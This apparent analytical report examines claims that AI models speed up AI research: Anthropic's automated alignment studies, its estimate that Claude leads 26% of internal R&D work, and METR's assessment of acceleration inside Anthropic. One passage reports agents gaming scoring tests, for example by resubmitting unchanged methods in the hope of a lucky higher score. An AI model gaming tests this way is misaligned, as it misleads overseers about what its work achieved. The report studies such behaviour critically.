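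The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' "most effective" method, but Wen and colleagues say it had closed 78% of the original gap. The team may therefore never have tested the method that closed 97% of the gap at production scale. The team also suspects that its simple way of getting judgements out of the model partly explains the small gain. Nobody has shown that the agents' best ideas would help a commercial model, though this result doesn't rule it out.

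People chose the problem, which Anthropic calls "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective score. They also wrote the scoring rules, put a lot of effort into making the tests hard to cheat, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents settled on similar ideas and closed less than 70% of the gap.

### Claude Sonnet 5 and a checkpoint of Opus 4.8

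A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), fixed some of these problems. The team had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small public models. The agents never saw the test questions, and the team also hid one whole benchmark for each behaviour from them. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and the top method for each behaviour also outscored the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

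The comparison with humans was weaker than in April. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, but could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved their scores by a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high.

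Claude's best method was 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger, with a chart that shows the agents closing 85% of the deception gap and humans closing 20%. The 85% is an average of the agents' results after long searches, while the 20% is an average of six people's single attempts.

The same study includes a small experiment in which one Claude model helped train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%.

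This is much more direct evidence of a model improving another model than anything in OpenAI's February launch post, because training on Sonnet 5's data changed the checkpoint's parameters. But Anthropic's claim that the solution was "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure compares two different jobs. The production procedure must handle far more than ten behaviours, while Sonnet 5 could aim at the audit used to score it. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

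### Two incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic also compared Claude with a person on two ordinary engineering tasks, diagnosing the crashing training jobs and making the API fixes. It says Claude traced the crashes to a debugging flag in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

The result is easy to believe because Claude could switch the setting on and off and see whether the jobs crashed. The time saved is harder to assess because Anthropic does not say who made the two-to-three-day estimate. Taken literally, with eight-hour days, the estimate implies that Claude was 8 to 12 times as fast. But "days of work" could mean one engineer's effort or the time until the jobs were running again, and several engineers working together on an urgent fault might have found the flag sooner.

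The four-year estimate for the 800 API fixes came from the engineer who oversaw Claude. That engineer knew the code but was also judging the success of their own project. At 250 working days a year, the estimate comes to 1.25 days per fix, which is believable for someone working through unfamiliar code.

Staff would otherwise have skipped these fixes, so Claude didn't necessarily save Anthropic four years of work. An engineer with two weeks might have fixed only the few bugs that caused most of the errors.

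| Job | Measured result | Human comparison | Who supplied the human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini kernel | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | "Weeks" or "several months" of work | Google, with no engineer named |
| Speeding up small-model training | About 52 times as fast | 4 times as fast in four to eight hours | Anthropic, with no method given |
| Training a strong model with a weak teacher | 97% of the gap closed | 23% in seven days | Two of the study's authors, who did the work |
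| Crashing training jobs | Cause found in about two hours | Two to three days | Anthropic, with nobody named |
| API errors | Errors cut by a factor of a thousand | Four years | The engineer overseeing Claude |

### What an automatic test can settle

A result with an automatic test is the easiest kind to check because anyone who has the code and the test can rerun the test, without knowing how the AI found the answer or trusting the company that reports it. Checking an answer is also usually much quicker than searching for one. For example, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that all of them touch a central sphere without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Google published the arrangement, and a short program can confirm it by calculating the distances.

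Google's engineering results are harder for outsiders to check, because only Google can time its kernel inside a Gemini training run. But outsiders can test whether the method works. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *Waypoint* (2026) applied another open version to almost the same job as Google's, choosing tile sizes for matrix multiplication, but on ordinary processors. After 100 rounds, the system had found a rule whose choices came within 2% of the best available, by the project's own estimate of running time. These results lend credibility to Google's 23% figure but don't confirm it. Anthropic has released the code for both of its agent projects, so other researchers can repeat the experiments on public models.

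An agent may find a way to score well on a test without doing the job well. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which a user told Claude that its true goal was a good result on a hidden test set, and required 20 submissions. The last 13 were variations of one algorithm with different random seeds. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods in the August study. In most of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance.

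A test of the result cannot show that the AI was necessary. AlphaEvolve found a way to remove unneeded bits from a circuit in a TPU, and Google's chip designers confirmed that the change was correct. Novikov and colleagues note that other design software, used later in the process, independently found the same improvement.

### Why successes alone give no success rate

Companies rarely publish how many jobs they tried a model on, so its success rate usually can't be calculated. Google did publish this for mathematics, where it tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems, matched the best known answer on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. For its own infrastructure, it described four successful projects in 2025 but did not say how many others it had tried. OpenAI also listed jobs for GPT-5.3-Codex without saying how many had been attempted in total.

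Unless a company reports how many jobs its agents attempted, even impressive examples are compatible with a very low success rate. A company that gives its agents 10,000 jobs a month will have 100 successes to choose from if only 1% of the jobs go well. The examples prove that the agents can do such work, which is useful to know when the ability is new, but they don't show how likely the agents are to succeed at the next job.

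Leaving out failures also makes AI seem to save more time than it does. Suppose an engineer would need two days to fix each of ten bugs, or half a day to give a bug to an agent and check its answer. If the agent fixes three and only those are published, every example shows a fourfold speedup. But the engineer spends five days on the agent's ten attempts and another 14 fixing the other seven bugs, so the whole job takes 19 days instead of 20, a speedup of about 5%.

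Fixed tests partly avoid this problem, because a company that runs the same test on every model cannot choose a different task each time to suit the result. Chen and colleagues also reported results for all ten behaviours they studied, including flattery, where the agents closed only 26% of the gap. But both companies chose tasks that a program can score, and much of the work of building a model has no such test. To get a success rate for that work, Anthropic has had Claude grade records of its staff's sessions. It also used model ratings to estimate that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research and development.

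## Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads a quarter of its research work

The 26% figure comes from a measure that Anthropic published on 17 September 2026. The measure covers the whole range of the company's model research and development.

### From work records to a percentage

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic made the estimate. Anthropic started with about 15,000 research and development tasks, sampled from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation.

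The levels come from the scale that Epoch AI proposed in June.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Under 10% for levels 0 to 2 together |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Included above |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of a task that a person drives and reviews | Included above |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | About 65% |
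| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |

Suppose a new training recipe has made a model worse at mathematics. At level 3, a researcher decides which comparisons to run, has Claude write the code for each, and interprets the combined results. At level 4, the researcher still chooses the question, but asks Claude to explain why the scores fell and then corrects or approves its answer.

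Anthropic reported that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August, including the 26% it led. News reports differ slightly on the starting point. IT之家 puts the share Claude led in February at under 1%, Huamani puts it at zero, and KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, a Reuters story, gives 1% for March. All three fit a share that was close to zero in February and reached 1% in March.

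To turn the ratings into a share of work, Anthropic also needs to decide how much each category counts, and that choice can change the result. If Claude leads only the plotting of results, and plotting makes up 26% of tasks but 10% of staff hours, then Claude leads 26% of the work when weighted by tasks and 10% when weighted by staff hours. Weighting by staff hours also makes a job count for less as Claude takes it over, because people spend fewer hours on it.

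### How easily the figure could move

A rough calculation gives an idea of how sensitive the 26% is. Assume that the true degree of automation follows a bell curve across the work, and that the judge rounds down to the nearest level. In a bell curve, 26% of the work lies more than 0.64 standard deviations above the average, and 90% lies above a point 1.28 standard deviations below it. Levels 3 and 4 are then 1.92 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is about half a level. A slightly different judge would have produced very different headlines:

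| Judge | Claude leads | Claude collaborates or leads |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a level stricter | 13% | 79% |
| As published | 26% | 90% |
| A quarter of a level more generous | 44% | 96% |

The rise since February also looks less abrupt on this calculation. A share of 1% corresponds to a point 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the average would have risen by about 0.9 of a level in six months. That is a large change, but less dramatic than the 26-fold rise in the share suggests. If the average rose by another half-level, the share Claude leads would reach a little over 60%.

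The figure is meant to change as Claude models improve, but a change of judge could also affect it. If Anthropic replaced the judge with a newer model halfway through the series, some of the apparent rise might come from the replacement. The company could rule this out by having the new judge rate the earlier months again, although the records for those months would be older and possibly less detailed.

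Claude's share also depends on which tasks a team takes on. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a month and Claude leads 10 of them. Because Claude makes small experiments easier to run, the team adds 20 that it would previously have skipped, all led by Claude. Claude's share rises from 10% to 25% (30 / 120), although people still do everything they did before. A reader of Redwood Research's blog had made this objection before Anthropic published the measure, calling the fraction of work done by AI "relatively useless" because having AI changes what work a company does.

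Using one fixed list of tasks for every month would prevent this kind of drift, but the list would still reflect the month it came from. A list from July includes work that staff took on only because Claude was available and leaves out work they had stopped doing since February. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if AI developers coordinate to slow down.

### When people supervise less closely

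The difference between "leads" and "autonomous" depends on how closely people supervise the work, and they have little time to do so. By August, Anthropic's interactive agents ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Under Epoch AI's definition, Claude leads a task even if it does nearly everything alone and a researcher only skims and approves a summary. Some of the 26% may therefore be closer to level 5 than the label suggests. Anthropic's automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people, according to IT之家. But it looks for dangerous behaviour, so it does not replace a researcher checking whether an experiment was sound.

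### Claude as the judge of Claude

A Claude model judging Claude's work may rate it higher because the style is familiar, and may miss the same errors Claude missed. If Claude misdiagnoses a bug in a plausible way, the judge could easily accept the diagnosis for the same reasons.

The records may overstate Claude's role, because an agent logs every step while two researchers who solve a problem at a whiteboard may leave no record. Agents also describe their own work, and a confident description can make a contribution look bigger than it was, much as Anthropic's staff at first overrated Mythos Preview's discoveries.

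The estimate could also be too low, because a researcher who announces a result on Slack may not mention that Claude produced it. Without an independent check, it is hard to tell which bias is larger. The trend is more reliable than the level, since a judge that always slightly overestimates Claude's role will still detect a rise, as long as Anthropic keeps the same judge and the records stay equally complete.

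The best check would be to have the people who did the work rate a random sample of it without seeing Claude's ratings. A high rate of agreement would not be enough, because the disagreements could all be in the same direction. If Claude and the staff agreed on 85% of the work, and Claude chose "leads" where staff chose "collaborates" on the other 15%, the staff's figure would be 11%, compared with 26% from Claude's ratings.

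Anthropic said in September that it planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor measures like this one. METR has already had access to internal data for its own assessment.

### A share of tasks and a share of what matters

A few short tasks can matter far more than many long ones. Deciding which training recipe to scale up might take one meeting, but the decision can commit a large cluster for weeks. If people choose the wrong one, the next model may be no better even if Claude leads most of the remaining tasks and does them well.

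Some press coverage blurred this distinction. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, described the shift from collaborating to leading as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Choosing a research direction is one possible task on the list, but Claude can lead hundreds of others without doing so.

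Epoch AI had warned about related problems when it proposed the scale. It called its own ratings "quite subjective" and said that a useful trend would require knowing which tasks have to be automated before AI research can run by itself. Some human tasks may be unnecessary. For example, AI systems doing research might not need to write each other memos if they have other ways of communicating. AI might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list based on human jobs would miss.

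Anthropic had answered part of this objection in June. It argued that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it said Claude does well. On this view, Claude's share of tasks is a reasonable guide to its share of progress. Anthropic added that even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems, people could focus on choosing them, and each person would direct far more work.

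That is a good argument against dismissing routine work, but it does not make all tasks equally important. Anthropic also reported that its staff now had far more ideas, tools and projects than the company could pursue. This makes choosing well among them more valuable, and Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's ability to do that.

### Success in open-ended coding sessions

In June, Anthropic had published two other measures graded by Claude. One is the success rate of Claude Code sessions inside the company. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. Anthropic reports the rate separately for trivial, routine and substantial tasks, and for open-ended problems, where the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like. One example is the crashing training jobs that Claude traced to a debugging flag.

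Claude's success rate on open-ended problems rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Even if the judge is somewhat lenient, an improvement this large is probably real.

At a 76% success rate, people still have a lot to do on longer projects. If a project needed five such sessions in a row, each with an independent 76% chance of success, all five would succeed only about 25% of the time (0.76^5). At the earlier rate of 26%, all five would have succeeded about 0.1% of the time. In practice, an engineer can rescue a failing session, which is one reason Claude can be very useful long before it can work alone.

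The definition has a weakness, because a lack of corrections can mean either that the work was good or that nobody looked closely. An engineer who accepts a wrong explanation for a crash has no reason to correct it, and the judge may accept it too. Anthropic could look for such cases by checking some weeks later whether the fixes had held.

Anthropic says that changes in workload can make the rates fluctuate in the short term. Over longer periods, engineers may have learned which open-ended problems Claude handles well and kept the rest for themselves, which would raise the rates. They may also have become more ambitious as the models improved, which would lower the rates and hide some of Claude's progress.

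### Choosing the next step in an investigation

The other measure from June tests research judgement. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session it found a moment when the researcher chose a direction that temporarily led the work off course. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's proposed step or the researcher's was better.

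Across 129 of these moments, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026, a difference of about 17 moments. With a sample of this size, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Almost any sensible alternative has a good chance of beating a known mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like and uses the human choices as a fixed baseline for comparing models.

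Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The company describes this as a check on bias in the judge, since a judge that simply favoured Claude's suggestions would have favoured them in this set too.

The 20% also puts a rough limit on that kind of bias. Suppose the judge picks Claude's suggestion in a fraction b of cases regardless of quality, and judges fairly in the rest:

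observed win rate = b + (1 − b) × fair win rate

In the set with strong human moves, b cannot be more than about 0.2, or Claude would have won more often. If b were as high as 0.2 on the detours too, the fair win rate would be (0.64 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 55% for Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.5's would fall from 51% to 39%. This bias could make both models look better than they were, but it would not explain the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview.

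Hindsight is harder to rule out. The judge had access to the outcome of the researcher's choice, which led to a detour in one set and worked well in the other, but nobody tried Claude's suggestions in either. This favors Claude in the first set and the researcher in the second. A judge that considered only the outcome would have given Claude 100% in the first set and 0% in the second. The actual results were 64% and about 20%, so the judge considered more than the outcome, but hindsight may still have influenced both.

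The two sets also suggest what would happen over a whole investigation. If w is the share of moments that are detours, and all the others are strong moves, then:

overall win rate = 0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

Claude would win half the time only if w were about 0.68, meaning that researchers took detours at more than two thirds of their decisions. This is a rough guide, because real sessions also contain ordinary moves in neither set, and the 20% figure covers several models together. Still, it makes a general claim of superhuman research judgement hard to support from this test. A model that is better than people at spotting their mistakes could still be valuable as a second opinion, provided they can tell when to listen to it.

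The researchers were already working with Claude in these sessions, so an earlier Claude model may have suggested some of the detours. In those cases the test would partly compare a new model with an old one.

### Outside reactions and OpenAI's figures

The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's September graph that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this projection in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) and considers it consistent with other evidence that AI is speeding up research.

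The first part of Todd's forecast is easy to believe, since Claude went from leading almost none of the work to leading a quarter of it in six months. The graph gives much less support to the second part, because no work was fully autonomous in August and so there was no trend at that level to extend. The tasks left until last are also likely to be the hardest to hand over.

EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reports that the investor Ben Horowitz named four conditions for models to build improved successors and said none had yet been met.

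No other developer is known to have published a comparable figure, although Anthropic has asked others to. OpenAI came closest in a 6 September post that used Epoch AI's task categories to sort what its researchers' coding agents write. *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, 龙's Chinese account of that post, gives the increases from January to August. Daily output per researcher grew by 198,200 tokens for research and infrastructure code, 158,800 for technical help and review, and 133,100 for launching, monitoring and debugging runs.

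These figures show what OpenAI's agents are used for, but they can't be converted into levels of automation. An agent may write 100,000 tokens while a researcher directs every step, or 5,000 while it leads the whole task. OpenAI also reported that its agents were completing more of their tasks successfully, though people still stepped in on complex ones. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI cautioned that its computing power had also grown considerably. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures.

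Anthropic and OpenAI now publish one measure in common, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's record in December, a month after OpenAI released its own. Pretraining loss can help show how quickly models are improving, but not how much of the work behind them AI did.

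## METR's inspection inside Anthropic

The 26% figure describes who does the work at Anthropic, not how fast its models are improving. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR investigate from inside the company whether that improvement had sped up. METR published its assessment on 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but it was very unsure about both the size and the cause of the acceleration.

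### What METR had to work with

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined effort equalled that of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use.

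According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the assessment, Anthropic shared measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power each had used, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results. No other outside organisation is known to have seen as much of an AI developer's research data.

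Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could turn down individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. For those models, METR had to rely on scores Anthropic had recorded.

METR also dated each model by the day when most Anthropic employees could start using it, since unreleased models have no launch date. These dates track the company's progress better than launch dates do, because a developer can hold back a finished model for months. If Anthropic had begun to delay its launches, a graph based on launch dates would have shown progress slowing even if research was going as fast as ever.

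Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens for using Anthropic's models. METR used most of them to analyse the data. Other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have also given METR access and tokens.

### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

METR's main published evidence is Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI. It is a version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Todd says Anthropic's version probably uses a larger set of internal benchmarks.

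An index of this kind places models and benchmarks on one scale. In its basic form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A program searches for the values of C, D and k that best fit all the recorded scores. The fitted values can be used to compare two models tested on different benchmarks, if enough other models' scores link those benchmarks.

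The next step is to plot each model's capability against its date and draw a line through the points. A line with a single bend can be written as:

capability = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

T is the date of the bend, which METR put in October 2025. The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it, so the acceleration is (b + c) / b. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader of METR's graph gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year. With an acceleration of 1.9, the earlier trend would have been about 15 points a year, so twelve months of recent progress would have taken about 23 months at the earlier rate.

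| METR's estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

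This assumption matters because benchmark results show which tasks are harder than others but don't fully settle how much harder. If an analyst assumed that the hardest tasks were closer together in difficulty than in METR's main analysis, the past year's gain might shrink by a third, from 29 points to about 19. The acceleration would then fall from 1.9 to about 1.3, even though every model had solved the same tasks. At the bottom of METR's range, 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration. The index therefore indicates that progress has likely sped up, but it can't establish a doubling without other evidence.

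The figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the old slope too shallow or its starting point misleading, and 1.9 too high. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the combined figure a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. A simpler possibility is that other developers have sped up less. In that case, 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic but would not apply to the whole industry.

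Most of METR's team agreed on a rate about twice the old one. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR was unsure how far it extends to messier work, such as deciding whether a strange result is worth pursuing.

### Why the date of the bend matters

Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press simplified the comparison in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, writing that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's comparison period was the nineteen months from March 2024 to October 2025. One reason METR gave for why it might be wrong was that Anthropic may have been unusually slow for part of that period, in which case a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration.

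Putting the bend in the wrong place can also hide a real change. If progress permanently doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, but only in January 2026, Anthropic would have gained about 26 points in the year from October 2025, and a comparison based on that year would show an acceleration of 1.75. If progress had instead doubled in July 2025, the three fast months before October would have raised the earlier period's average to about 17 points a year, and the apparent acceleration would be about 1.7.

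Those errors make a true doubling look smaller, but a one-off jump makes research look faster than it is. Suppose progress stayed at 15 points a year, except that one unusually strong model added an extra 10 points at once. That year's gain would be 25 points, or 1.67 times the usual amount, even though research was no faster after the jump than before.

Claude Mythos Preview was an obvious candidate for such a jump. According to Mowshowitz, one could argue from the public models alone that it raised the trend line without changing its slope. That argument is much harder to sustain with the unreleased models included, because they continue to improve faster than the old trend. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published in a system card, to about 1.9.

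The trend may have both jumped and become steeper. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that the points still fitted well, with the slope after the jump 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to benefit from the new model, gave a ratio of 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double the old rate only recently.

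These are one reader's fits to points read from a published graph, so the second decimal place means little, but they show how much the estimates depend on a few models. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes each such pair to be different checkpoints of the same pre-trained model. If so, the paired models are not fully independent evidence of how fast Anthropic is improving.

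Epoch AI has looked for acceleration more systematically, by comparing a single straight line with several alternatives, including a line with one bend and smooth curves that get steeper over time. It uses a statistical criterion to judge whether the bend improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. This guards against the common mistake of picking the date where noisy scores seem to turn most sharply and reporting the turn as a discovery. If the true trend is a smooth, steepening curve, there is no correct date for the bend, and an average over the past year will understate the latest rate.

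### What nearly solved tests do to the index

Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that its models already get almost everything right. This is a problem because the index formula magnifies small differences between high scores. If k is 1, raising a model's score from 50% to 51% corresponds to a capability gain of 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% corresponds to a gain of 0.70, nearly 18 times as much. On a test with 100 questions, one lucky guess by a high-scoring model could look like a substantial advance.

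Saturation can also hide progress. If 2% of the official answers to a test are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 98%, and a more capable model can't show its advantage on that test. Harder benchmarks are needed to measure the difference. METR has had similar trouble with its own tests. After Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, it was difficult to estimate an upper limit for the model's abilities, and Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months might be real or a statistical artefact.

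Developers can add harder tests, but people usually design new benchmarks around what current models can't do, and companies then train models to do better on them. dprkay suspects that this cycle may push capability indexes towards straight lines whatever the underlying rate of progress.

Two weeks after its assessment, METR returned to the problem in a separate study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The study concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

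### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Taken literally, the guess implies a smaller effect than "twice as fast" suggests. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the current rate is 2, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.8. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2, so AI makes today's progress about 1.67 times as fast (2 / 1.2). But the 80% covers only what has been added since October 2025, and AI was already helping before then. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work. AI's total contribution must therefore be larger.

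METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept adding computing power, which presumably kept models improving, but steady growth in an input would produce steady improvement. For improvement to accelerate, some input has to start growing faster or being used better.

dprkay wondered whether METR's finding rules out only a lasting change in the growth of compute. Mythos Preview might have used far more compute than the Opus models around it without changing the overall trend. That could help explain a jump with that model, but not why the models that followed kept improving faster than before.

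Hiring is another possible cause. Of the eleven researchers METR quoted, one called it probably the biggest factor in the speedup, and dprkay counted one other who mentioned it. But Anthropic has grown quickly for years, so hiring explains the bend only if its research staff began to grow faster or the new recruits were unusually good.

The published evidence for AI's role comes partly from interviews. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, though the benefit depends on how good the additional ideas are and whether there are enough chips to test them.

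METR also had the results of informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. In October, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The poll has the same problems as Anthropic's earlier staff surveys and one more, since people voting with emoji can normally see how their colleagues have voted. Staff estimates roughly tripled between the March survey and the October poll, which is as much a reason for caution about the estimates as a sign of better models.

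None of this is enough to produce a figure of 80%. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR had cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration. METR's main reasons are redacted, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. Anthropic's researchers, who knew far more than outsiders about what had changed, disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

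Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. This is a modest reason to trust its judgement, because people who change their minds after seeing private data are more persuasive than people whose expectations it confirms, although they can still misread it.

METR also found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. This is consistent with Anthropic's own ratings, in which Claude led a quarter of the work but did none of it autonomously. If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it has done so mainly by making people more productive.

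The finding does not rule out that AI is making significant contributions under supervision, or is working alone on less important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early indications that AI might soon contribute autonomously to the most important parts.

METR looked for obstacles that might stop progress from accelerating further. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it found no obvious ones for the next year. This is surprising given Amdahl's law, and OpenAI has named computing power as a limit on its own research. METR may have had good answers to both points, but Anthropic redacted the details of the analysis, so readers can't tell how thoroughly METR tested for such limits.

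### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and indicate which findings depended on the redacted material. It also kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

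A table in the assessment lists the kinds of evidence METR could not describe publicly, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same amount of computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because, if compute was growing no faster than before, better methods are the obvious possible cause of the acceleration.

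Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a competitor that learned which stage of training had improved most would know where to concentrate its effort, even without technical details. If several companies moved faster as a result, publication could increase the risks that METR was there to assess.

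The same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial position, which gives it a reason to redact more than safety requires. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is in charge of the company's safety policy as Responsible Scaling Officer, said in a post on X that he agreed with much of what METR had concluded. He reportedly added that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster, and that removing them made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and said that the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

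Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published index. That may be true of the evidence as a whole, since METR's team settled on a rate of about double even though some analyses of the index gave figures as low as 1.1. But METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. An unredacted report would help readers judge the evidence, but it might not settle the question.

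One redaction removed a rival explanation. dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher, identified only as L, whose preferred interpretation appears in the assessment as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Readers therefore cannot judge whether it is better than METR's.

Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety research. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this question. The public therefore has no outside check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to making its faster-improving models safe, though the decision does not affect the estimate of acceleration.

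METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, which seems a reasonable precaution. METR's reliance on companies for access probably matters more than this conflict. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

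### The August risk report and the factor of two

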